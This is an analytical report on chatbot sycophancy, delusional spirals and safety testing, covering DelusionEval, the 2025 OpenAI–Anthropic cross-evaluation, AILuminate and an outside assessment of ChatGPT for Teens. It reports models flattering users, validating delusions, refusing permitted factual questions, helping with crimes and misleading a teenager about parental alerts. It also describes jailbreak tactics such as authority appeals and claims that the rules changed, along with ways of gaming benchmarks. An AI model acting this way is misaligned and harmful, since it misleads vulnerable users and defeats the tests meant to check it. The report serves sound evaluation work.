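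Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the GPT-4o update came out in April, the same month ChatGPT gained memory across conversations, but add that growing use might explain the pattern. The update is unlikely to have caused most of these cases, because OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. Memory, or GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour, would fit the dates better.

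Neither study can show whether today's models do the same. To test this, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users' logs and had other models write the next reply in each. Every model received the same original conversation, including the original chatbot's earlier replies. The table shows how often the models' replies contained delusional content, such as support for a false belief or a claim to be sentient, and how often they facilitated violence or self-harm.

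| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 0.4% or less |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

All the model families showed these behaviours, but at very different rates. Within OpenAI's line, delusional content rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the problem, even if the training method encourages it, but can also make it worse without noticing. Larger models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to users and similar sentiments in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

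A low score for delusional content does not always mean a good reply. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, scored low but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies scored for that, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Long conversations also weakened the safeguards. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

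Much of the gap between GPT-4o's two rows comes from how the researchers chose the material. They picked stretches of conversation in which a chatbot had behaved badly, so even an identical model would probably do better on a second try. But the retest left out ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which may have made the original replies worse. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that *DelusionEval* may understate the problem in some real products. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work and an OpenAI model did the scoring, so small differences in OpenAI's favour deserve some suspicion. The gap between 15.6% and 70.0% is too large to explain this way.

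None of these studies estimates how common delusional spirals are. All three draw on people who came forward because something had gone wrong, and none counts the users to whom nothing happened. The studies are also not fully independent, because *DelusionEval* reuses the chat logs, and the Human Line Project supplied some of those logs and all 185 reports. The same person could therefore appear in all three. The studies can still describe how a spiral develops and compare how models respond to one.

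### Why two firms might both flatter

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because users prefer sycophantic models. An invented example shows how this could happen. Two companies sell similar chatbots, and each decides whether to restrain flattery. If only one company flatters, it attracts some of its rival's users. If both flatter, neither gains users from the other, and people come to trust chatbots a little less, so both earn slightly less than if neither had flattered. The table gives one company's profit in each case, and the same figures apply to its rival.

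| The company's choice | If the rival restrains flattery | If the rival flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain flattery | 95 | 80 |
| Flatter | 115 | 90 |
| Flatter, with an expected liability of 25 | 90 | 65 |

Without liability, a company earns more by flattering users, whatever its rival does. It earns 115 instead of 95 if the rival holds back, and 90 instead of 80 if the rival flatters. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies flatter and earn 90 each, although each would earn 95 if both held back.

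The companies would both gain 5 from an agreement to restrain flattery, but each could gain another 20 by breaking it. A published test of sycophancy would help because a company that saw its rival flattering again could do the same, which would return both to 90. The company that cheated would have gained 20 once and lost 5 in every later period, so after four of those periods its net gain would be zero. The agreement could hold if the companies cared enough about the future and the test detected cheating quickly.

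With an expected liability of 25, such as a 5% chance of paying 500 in damages, the companies no longer need to trust each other. Flattering now earns 90 if the rival holds back, compared with 95 for restraint, and 65 if the rival flatters, compared with 80 for restraint. Each company therefore does better by holding back, whatever it expects from the other. Restraint is the better choice in both cases only if the expected liability is above 20. At 15, for example, flattering would still earn more against a restrained rival (100 instead of 95) but less against a flattering one (75 instead of 80), so one company might flatter while the other held back.

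If users never noticed what flattery does to them, two flattering companies might earn 100 each instead of 90, with the other payoffs unchanged. Both would still flatter, but they would have no reason to agree to stop, because an agreement would cost each of them 5. Users would be harmed just as much, but neither company would lose money from that harm. A voluntary norm depends on the industry losing something from its own bad behaviour. Liability would work even without such a loss. With a charge of 25, a flattering company would earn 90 if its rival held back and 75 if its rival flattered, compared with 95 and 80 if it held back itself.

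In practice, courts are still working out how far liability extends. A family can sue over a death, but nobody will sue because three weeks of flattery made their friends seem a fifth of a point less satisfying. Lawsuits may therefore push companies to stop their products from reinforcing delusions, but not to reduce everyday flattery.

### Can less flattery win customers?

The example assumes that flattery attracts users, but there is some evidence against that. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the extra flattery made people like the chatbot slightly less. Participants, who did not know which model they had, also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. That effect is nearly four times as large as flattery's, which suggests that a company can win more users with a better model than with a more flattering one.

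Some users also come to resent flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who felt that praise for everything made its feedback meaningless, and some who lost confidence in their work when they realised the praise was empty. Others valued the validation and said it helped them. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update suggests it thought obvious flattery was bad for business. The company later reduced delusional replies sharply between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and ChatGPT still reached a billion weekly users in 2026, though it had many other reasons to grow.

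All this makes it unlikely that a company would earn 115 by flattering more than its rivals do today, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could flatter less than they do and keep its users. In experiments by Naveed and Fain and by Ibrahim and colleagues, people liked the less flattering versions less. The accurate persona's low marks for respect suggest that its manner was part of the problem, so a model that corrects people more tactfully might do better.

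These experiments measured ratings and stated preferences, mostly after short conversations, and did not track whether paying customers switched products. Any large developer could test whether flattery keeps subscribers by giving some of them a less flattering version for six months and publishing how many cancelled.

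## The OpenAI and Anthropic joint test of 2025 and open tests since

A company that tests only its own chatbot tends to look for the faults it already knows about. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and published the results that August. Other groups have built tests that any developer can use. These cover more companies, but usually with less cooperation from the developers.

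### What the two companies let each other test

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four models then used in ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply. The Claude models can also do this when their reasoning setting is on.

OpenAI's researchers tested Claude through its public API. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept their safety training. The exercise therefore tested how well that training worked without much of the product layer. It did not measure how often the ChatGPT or Claude apps fail, and OpenAI warned against reading the results as a like-for-like ranking.

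OpenAI tested whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), invent facts, and deceive people while carrying out tasks. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, describes that company's half. Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated interactions, and another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns each. Much of this work concerned sabotage, blackmail and whistleblowing, which matter little to someone chatting on a phone, but it also produced more relevant results on flattery, misuse and refusals.

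### Flattery and misuse

Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model. In the worst cases, models validated the delusions of simulated users, some of whom were paranoid. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, typically after pushing back at first. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that the problem was worse in longer conversations. A test that scored only the first reply could have recorded the pushback and passed both models.

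GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with serious crimes, including terrorist attacks, and often did so after little more than a direct request.

o4-mini did better than Claude on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which seems to contradict this. VentureBeat likewise counts o4-mini among the models that resist jailbreaks. Both results can be right. A jailbreak test checks whether a trick can get a model past its rules. Anthropic's test checked whether the model would refuse a fairly plain request, sometimes under a permissive system prompt. A company that ran only the jailbreak test could easily have thought o4-mini was safe.

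One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests closely resembles the use of a real consumer product. The researchers told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to get it to break this rule. Far-fetched stories, such as a prize for "Tutor of the Month", failed against every model. A calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor reviewing the model's teaching was the most effective, and worked on all but one model.

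The two best models had different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy but tended to accept claims that the rules had changed mid-conversation. OpenAI's o3 rejected such claims but was more likely to give in to appeals to authority or a good cause. This is some evidence that these failures don't all have the same cause. A tester who tried only one kind of argument could also rank either model first, depending on the argument.

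### Refusing to answer or inventing an answer

OpenAI also asked the models factual questions with web search turned off. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them, while OpenAI's models usually answered and were wrong more often. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more information.

Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two chatbots face 100 questions and each is right half the time when it answers. The first answers every question, giving 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The second refuses 70 questions and gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Suppose also that each right answer adds one point. If a wrong answer does a third as much harm as a right answer does good, the first chatbot scores about 33 and the second scores 10. If a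 wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, as one about a medicine might, the first scores −100 and the second −30.

On the second of OpenAI's two factual tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The Claude models made fewer mistakes, roughly in proportion to how many fewer questions they answered. A cautious chatbot should have a better ratio, because it ought to refuse the questions it would get wrong. On music, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions and got only a quarter of the rest right. It may have known less than o3, or been poor at judging what it knew.

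These results are weak evidence about apps that can search the web, since OpenAI notes that current models do very well on such questions when they can browse.

Anthropic's tests had the opposite result on which company's models refuse too much. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Declining to guess a date of birth and declining a request that merely sounds dangerous are different behaviors, so a shared test would need to score them separately.

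### What each company learned

OpenAI said Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what it already knew. It had already made reducing sycophancy and cooperation with misuse a priority, and had found in its own tests that reasoning models did best. It singled out Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, on subjects such as spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing, as a useful addition.

Anthropic received evidence of specific weaknesses in Claude. Besides the high refusal rate, OpenAI found that Claude was easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, and that in one scenario it did worse with reasoning turned on. But part of the gap came from mistakes by OpenAI's automatic grader. In another scenario, Claude was about level with o3 once OpenAI had allowed for those mistakes.

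Both companies' methods could have skewed the comparison. In one test, OpenAI's researchers replayed to Claude messages that people at OpenAI had found could get past other specific models. Claude did well, but nobody had searched for the messages that would work best on it. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score conversations, and any AI judge may be biased. Most of Anthropic's tests also used a text format that did not follow OpenAI's API guidance, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models.

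Unusually, both companies published results that favoured their competitor. Anthropic rated o3 as better behaved overall than Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported that Claude was slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions over a user's. These admissions make the reports more credible. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite.

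### Why they left out unreleased models

OpenAI's report says that the exercise covered publicly released models but does not explain why. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI said it left out GPT-5 because it had not released the model yet. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have feared attention from competition regulators.

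Commercial caution could also explain it. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms of service that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Even so, a company that worries about how a rival uses its released model will be more reluctant to share its next one.

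Leaving out new models made the results less useful to the public. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about three weeks before the reports came out, so readers learned about faults in models that the company was already replacing. A test before release could have let the company fix faults before anyone used the product.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second round, although the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini told TechCrunch he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, a later open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. Outsiders can use it to run similar audits without an agreement between companies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute,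 examines sabotage and fraud by AI agents, which are not closely related to consumer harm.

Companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI does not belong, nor do any startups. The forum therefore does not include the makers of Grok and Character.AI, two of the products with the worst results in the simulated suicide conversations.

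### AILuminate, a graded test for any chatbot

AILuminate is meant to be a standard test that doesn't depend on rivals agreeing to cooperate. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, built it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The test covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and bad advice on health or money.

Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test. The product answers each prompt once, and a group of specially trained AI models judges whether the answer violates the standard. People check a small share of these judgments. The grade depends mainly on how the product compares with a reference system. The table shows what the grades would mean if the reference system failed 2% of 12,000 prompts.

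| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Fewer than 120 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |

In this example, a parent who sees "Very Good" might not guess that the product could have given more than 100 bad answers. "Good" means only that the product is about as safe as the reference system. "Excellent" is the only grade with an absolute standard, and no product had reached it in version 1.0.

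Uptake of the AILuminate benchmarks is fairly wide. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models tested across the whole family. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first results covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as the vendors of greatest public interest, and that companies that sponsored the work could choose to be included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but that every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks.

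Employees of Google and Meta are among the paper's authors, so companies that take the test also helped write it. That probably makes them more willing to accept their grades, but it is also a reason for outsiders to check where the pass marks are set.

AILuminate's largest weakness for consumer products is that every test conversation ends after one reply. It can detect when a chatbot answers a plain request for harmful information, but not harms that build up slowly. The graded benchmark also leaves out image generators. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot with 774 prompts for sexual or violent pictures, but they left image editing for possible later work, so the pilot would have missed the main problem with Grok.

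A second pilot, with prompts that combined pictures and text, shows how a low failure rate can mislead. Commercial products gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, compared with up to 14% for open models. But some open models were safe only because they misunderstood the request. A later version that understood the picture better could be more dangerous even with the same safety training.

### Training to the test

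Once a grade affects sales, developers have a reason to train for the test instead of for safety. Suppose a chatbot fails 2% of both the practice prompts and the hidden ones, and its developer trains it on good answers to all 12,000 practice prompts. If the chatbot learns to recognise dangerous requests in general, both failure rates might fall to 0.5%. If it mainly learns the wording of the practice prompts, its practice rate might fall to 0.2% while its hidden rate falls only to 1.8%. A test with only public prompts would miss this difference.

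A developer that knows the subjects of a hidden test can also game it. Like the CNN and CCDH test, AILuminate counts only bad answers, so a chatbot could score well by refusing to discuss suicide at all. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a product to refuse the listed topics selectively. That rule would be much easier to enforce if the test included harmless questions.

Hidden prompts also become less secret with each use, because testing a chatbot through its developer's API requires sending the prompts to the developer's servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among many ways the benchmark could fail, along with leaks to the internet and suppliers who sell the same prompts twice. Their protections include keeping the scoring model private, banning training on the practice prompts, and refusing to let developers run the official test whenever they like. They had not adopted canaries,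 distinctive strings planted in the data that can later reveal whether a model trained on it.

MLCommons also adds new prompts from time to time and compares results on old and new ones. The comparison can reveal a difference only if there are enough new prompts. If a product fails 1% of the old prompts, it should fail about 10 of 1,000 new ones, but chance alone could make that 4 to 16. A true failure rate of 2% on the new prompts would produce about 20 failures and usually stand out, but a rate of 1.3% would produce about 13, which chance could explain.

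Grades also go out of date. Under AILuminate's rules, a company that advertises a grade must name the benchmark version and label results from retired versions obsolete. It also may not keep the grade after changing the product's system prompt, weights or safety features. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. These are good rules, but they are hard to apply to chatbots that change every few weeks. A quarterly retest would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's short-lived GPT-4o update. To keep grades current, developers would have to run the common test before each update, and an outside assessor would have to repeat it at times the company can't predict.

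### Shared work on suicide prevention

Companies have made less progress on a common test for long conversations with people in crisis. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with 145 partner organisations, held a workshop on the subject at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. More than 50 people attended, including clinicians, staff from AI companies and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The background paper, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), has an incomplete list of participants that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but not Google, xAI or any companion-app company.

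Most large developers agree that a chatbot should offer a crisis line, but they don't agree on what else it should do. As of February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk messages to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's approach included empathy and grounding exercises, which direct a distressed person's attention to their surroundings. Anthropic used a classifier to trigger a crisis banner. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public DeepSeek policy on the subject.

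Because of this disagreement, the same test reply could pass under one company's policy and fail under another's. Clinical practice gives some guidance. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can itself do harm, and that a helpline number is not a safety plan. A clinician and patient write a safety plan together, covering warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research by Santos and colleagues in which few of six chatbots consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. A test that gave full marks for a phone number would reward replies that clinicians find inadequate.

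OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly acknowledged trouble keeping safeguards working in long conversations. OpenAI found that its safeguards became less reliable as conversations grew longer. A filter may catch an explicit phrase in one message but miss a user who gradually persuades the model to treat the subject as fiction or research. Memory can make this worse by carrying a harmful idea into the next conversation.

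The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but without figures, parents and regulators can't tell how quickly the protection fades. *DelusionEval* showed that outsiders can measure this by adding earlier messages to a conversation. Every developer could be required to report failure rates on a shared test after, say, one, 20 and 100 exchanges. Companies could also run the test on realistic account histories, which outsiders lack.

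VERA-MH, which the mental health company Spring Health launched in 2025, is a candidate for such a test. Saltz and Leibowicz describe it as the first open-source evaluation for validating AI in mental health. They say it sets standard criteria for clinical accuracy and safety but is still at an early stage. Because it is open, clinicians can inspect the criteria and a small company can use the test without building its own. Developers can also train their models on it, so an outside assessor could keep the criteria public but write new, unpublished conversations for each official round.

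Besides approving the criteria, clinicians should score a sample of the same conversations as the AI judge, without seeing its marks. The organisers should publish how often the clinicians agree with the judge and with each other. When clinicians disagree about a reply, the test should probably not treat it as a clear failure.

Participants in the workshop broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to grade themselves by their own rules, and made a common benchmark a near-term priority. They also discussed having a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations for researchers to study. Such research could eventually show whether good scores are associated with better outcomes for users, which simulated conversations cannot establish. As of the workshop, the field still lacked common benchmarks and a trusted place to share information, and the participants' agreement did not commit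 any company to taking a test.

### Publishing bad results

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for products from leading vendors without naming them. This is reasonable for a draft, since an error in the test could unfairly damage a company, and anonymity may persuade more developers to take part. But anonymous results put little pressure on companies and don't show buyers which products are weak.

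As a compromise, the assessor could give companies a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to dispute errors and repair faults, then publish both the original score and the retest under the product's name. The assessor would also need to test live apps bought through ordinary accounts, because a company that expects a bad grade has little reason to volunteer for testing. It could then include the companion apps and Grok without their owners' agreement, provided their terms of service allowed automated testing.

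## ChatGPT for Teens and its outside assessor

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tests live apps through ordinary accounts, whether or not their developers cooperate. In October 2026 it gave its worst rating to ChatGPT for Teens, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August with new protections for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI has also spent the past year proposing how every developer should treat teenagers, so the test gives some idea of how well the company follows its own proposals.

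### What OpenAI launched

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for some accounts, rather than a separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18.

OpenAI calls that estimate age prediction. A machine-learning model uses the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day it is active and the topics of conversation. Adults mistaken for teenagers can verify their age and ask to have the protections removed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

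The main features are:

- Parental alerts: parents who link their account to their child's get a message when the system flags a high-risk conversation, for example about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder.
- Study mode: ChatGPT gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying the answer. Parents or teenagers can set Study Hours, when new chats start in this mode.
- Time controls: parents can close the app during Quiet Hours, and reminders suggest breaks.
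- Rules of behaviour: the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it is not graphic.

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period, including 390 different prompts on mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for outside help. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 on accounts registered to a 13-year-old.

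| What the reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals after the launch (about 52 of 201), compared with 23% before. This difference of about six replies could easily be chance, since the margin of error for the change is roughly eight percentage points if each prompt produced one independent reply. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is only just outside its margin of about nine points. These results are fairly good evidence that ChatGPT often failed to refer teenagers to help, but weak evidence that the launch made this worse overall.

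A reply that only urged the teenager to tell a parent counted as a miss. Misses made up 26% of replies, and no more than 6% of replies left out a trusted adult, so at least 20%, or about 40 replies, pointed to an adult but not to a hotline or any medical help. That may be enough for a teenager with a supportive family, but not for one who is afraid of a parent.

The averages also obscure large changes on individual topics. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the clinicians thought none of those prompts needed them.

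After the launch, replies became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Nearly every reply to the 201 prompts had asked a question before the launch, often whether the teenager was safe or had physical symptoms, but only 13% asked one afterwards. OpenAI may have cut questions because they keep users talking, but clinicians ask them to find out whether someone is in immediate danger. A rule against prolonging conversations would need an exception for questions that check for danger.

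The institute calls its comparison a natural experiment, but acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two periods. Running the same prompts on adult accounts both times would have helped separate the effect of a new model from that of the teen version. The institute also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed.

*ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the test doesn't reflect how the company's safeguards work in practice. OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. Both findings could be true, because the total number of hotline displays can rise even if each crisis conversation is less likely to include a hotline. More teenagers may use ChatGPT when school starts, or OpenAI may identify more users as teenagers. OpenAI could settle this by publishing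 the share of crisis conversations that included a hotline, by topic, for both periods.

### The missing alerts

In a separate test of parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers who explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

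The institute received four alerts in the rest of its testing, which ran for weeks. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations and not on how serious a single disclosure is.

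OpenAI has a different explanation. It told the institute that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it later added this to its help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but doesn't give the number readers most need, which is how many accounts were in each group.

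The comparison also can't separate the effect of an account's history from that of its plan, because the new accounts were free and the accounts that triggered alerts had paid subscriptions. A better test would link free and paid accounts, wait a day, and then send the same disclosure from each. The institute could also include accounts with months of ordinary homework questions, since it suspects that these are no better protected than new ones.

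Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who linked accounts after a frightening evening would have had no protection that night and would not have learned this from the help page. Some delay is also avoidable. The institute says that when it tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

Faster alerts would bring more false alarms and might make teenagers less open, and reports to the police involve the same trade-off. But ChatGPT should at least be honest about whether parents may be alerted. In one conversation, it told a 16-year-old on a linked account that it would not contact parents.

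### Age prediction and its errors

These protections help a teenager who signs up as an adult only if age prediction works. The institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and had testers write like younger teenagers, about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but no account switched to the teen version.

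OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately waits for several signals before predicting a user's age, which can take up to two weeks. The test stopped halfway through that period, so it doesn't show that age prediction fails. OpenAI also said that users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens.

The company has a reason to be careful about moving accounts out of the adult version. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to teenagers, and that the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would move 40 teenagers and about 48 adults, and those adults would then have to prove their age to an outside company. Waiting for more evidence reduces these mistakes but leaves teenagers in the adult version for longer.

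When a user says outright that they are 13, OpenAI could avoid much of this trade-off by applying the teen rules to that conversation immediately and deciding later what to do with the account. *SAFE-Teen* found that a prompt with the user's age greatly reduced failures. An adult who was joking about their age would lose very little.

The institute detected no difference between the teen version's answers for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so predicting age more precisely would currently make no difference within that version.

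### What held up and what did not

ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for self-harm or restrictive eating, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay. Clinical reviewers judged much of the content of its crisis replies sound. On eating disorders, for example, it refused to set a minimum calorie intake, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the teenager to see a doctor. The hotlines it gave were all current, unlike the one KORA's testers got from Meta AI.

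The rules against acting like a friend had little effect. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects before and after the launch, and most replies were functionally identical. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and told a teenager whose friends were worried about the chats, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In the violent roleplay tests, it sometimes said it would not continue a scene and then continued it.

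During one simulated psychosis conversation, a pop-up asked the tester which of two replies was better. This is a bad time to ask for a preference, especially because training on user approval is a likely cause of sycophancy. OpenAI could fix this without changing the model.

Some of the other findings reflect disagreements about what the product should do. In Study mode, a button marked "Show me the answer" often appeared. Teenagers could also leave the Study Hours their parents had set by deleting one word from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI confirmed to Fried that this flexibility was intentional. This is defensible for a homework tool, as long as parents know that Study Hours is a default they cannot enforce. Quiet Hours did close the app, but teenagers could get around it by changing the time zone on their device.

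### Does every company face the same yardstick?

The Youth AI Safety Institute rates all products on eight principles, set out in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. A product should keep children safe, be effective, prioritise fairness, put people first, support human connection, be trustworthy, use data responsibly, and be transparent and accountable. ChatGPT for Teens received two ratings of "unacceptable", four of "high" and two of "moderate".

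Rather than average these, reviewers base the overall rating on how serious and how likely each harm would be, and they give severe harms the most weight. Five kinds of severe harm count as "Red Lines": suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, beliefs that reflect impaired reality, and disordered eating. The institute currently expects a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell below that threshold on suicide and self-harm, impaired reality, and disordered eating. It offered some resource in 88% of the replies on suicide and self-harm that needed one, and in 83% of those on eating disorders.

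The scale is strict about severe harms, giving a rating of "high" if the harm is "unlikely" and "unacceptable" if it is "infrequent". Every chatbot in the simulated crisis tests failed sometimes, so applying the scale strictly could put nearly all of them in the worst category and give parents little help in choosing between them. The institute says its ratings involve judgment and do not follow mechanically from the formula.

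Companies other than OpenAI also get bad marks. Common Sense Media rates Claude as a moderate risk, and Grok and Google's AI search features as unacceptable. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists Meta AI as unacceptable, and both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini as high risk.

But these ratings don't all come from the same test. The institute writes a separate test plan for each product and has made its crisis tests more demanding since late 2025. It warns that comparing ChatGPT's old and new ratings does not directly measure how the product changed. Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT high risk. An earlier comparison in AI News' *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens* lists it as moderate risk and Claude as minimal risk.

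The new assessment also combines two ratings that used to be separate, one for ChatGPT in general and one for mental health support. Common Sense Media gave the earlier mental health rating of "unacceptable" after testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Claude's "moderate" rating and ChatGPT's "unacceptable" rating may therefore exaggerate the difference between the two products, which were fairly close in MIRROR-Eval's simulated suicide conversations. The institute could make its ratings comparable by running the same 201 prompts on every major chatbot in the same month.

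### Who pays for the tests

The institute receives funding from philanthropies and technology companies, including makers of products it rates. According to OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, the institute's supporters include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI and the institute's parent organisation are also political allies on one issue. In January 2026 they agreed to replace two competing California ballot measures on children and AI with a single one (Common Sense Media, 2026).

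The institute says it has complete editorial control. It asks companies for information before testing, finishes the assessment even if they don't respond, and shows them the findings before publication. Companies can correct facts but cannot approve or edit the result.

The institute's treatment of OpenAI is good evidence that these safeguards work. It gave its funder's product the worst possible rating and asked the company to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the protections worked. However, funding can influence which products an assessor tests next, and that is much harder to see from one report. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stronger laws, so it may gain from harsh findings.

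Companies also have trouble checking the results. AI News reports that Google complained it could not review the specific prompts used in an earlier assessment of Gemini. Prompts have to stay secret while in use, but the institute could publish each set after retiring it and report how often reviewers agreed. The institute would also be less dependent on any one large developer if they all paid it a fee, whatever their ratings.

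### The rules OpenAI proposes for everyone

OpenAI published its first teen blueprint in November 2025. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* lists five suggestions: identify teenagers, restrict harmful content, treat users of uncertain age as under 18, offer parental controls, and build features informed by research on teenagers. OpenAI was then facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and US senators had proposed banning chatbots for minors.

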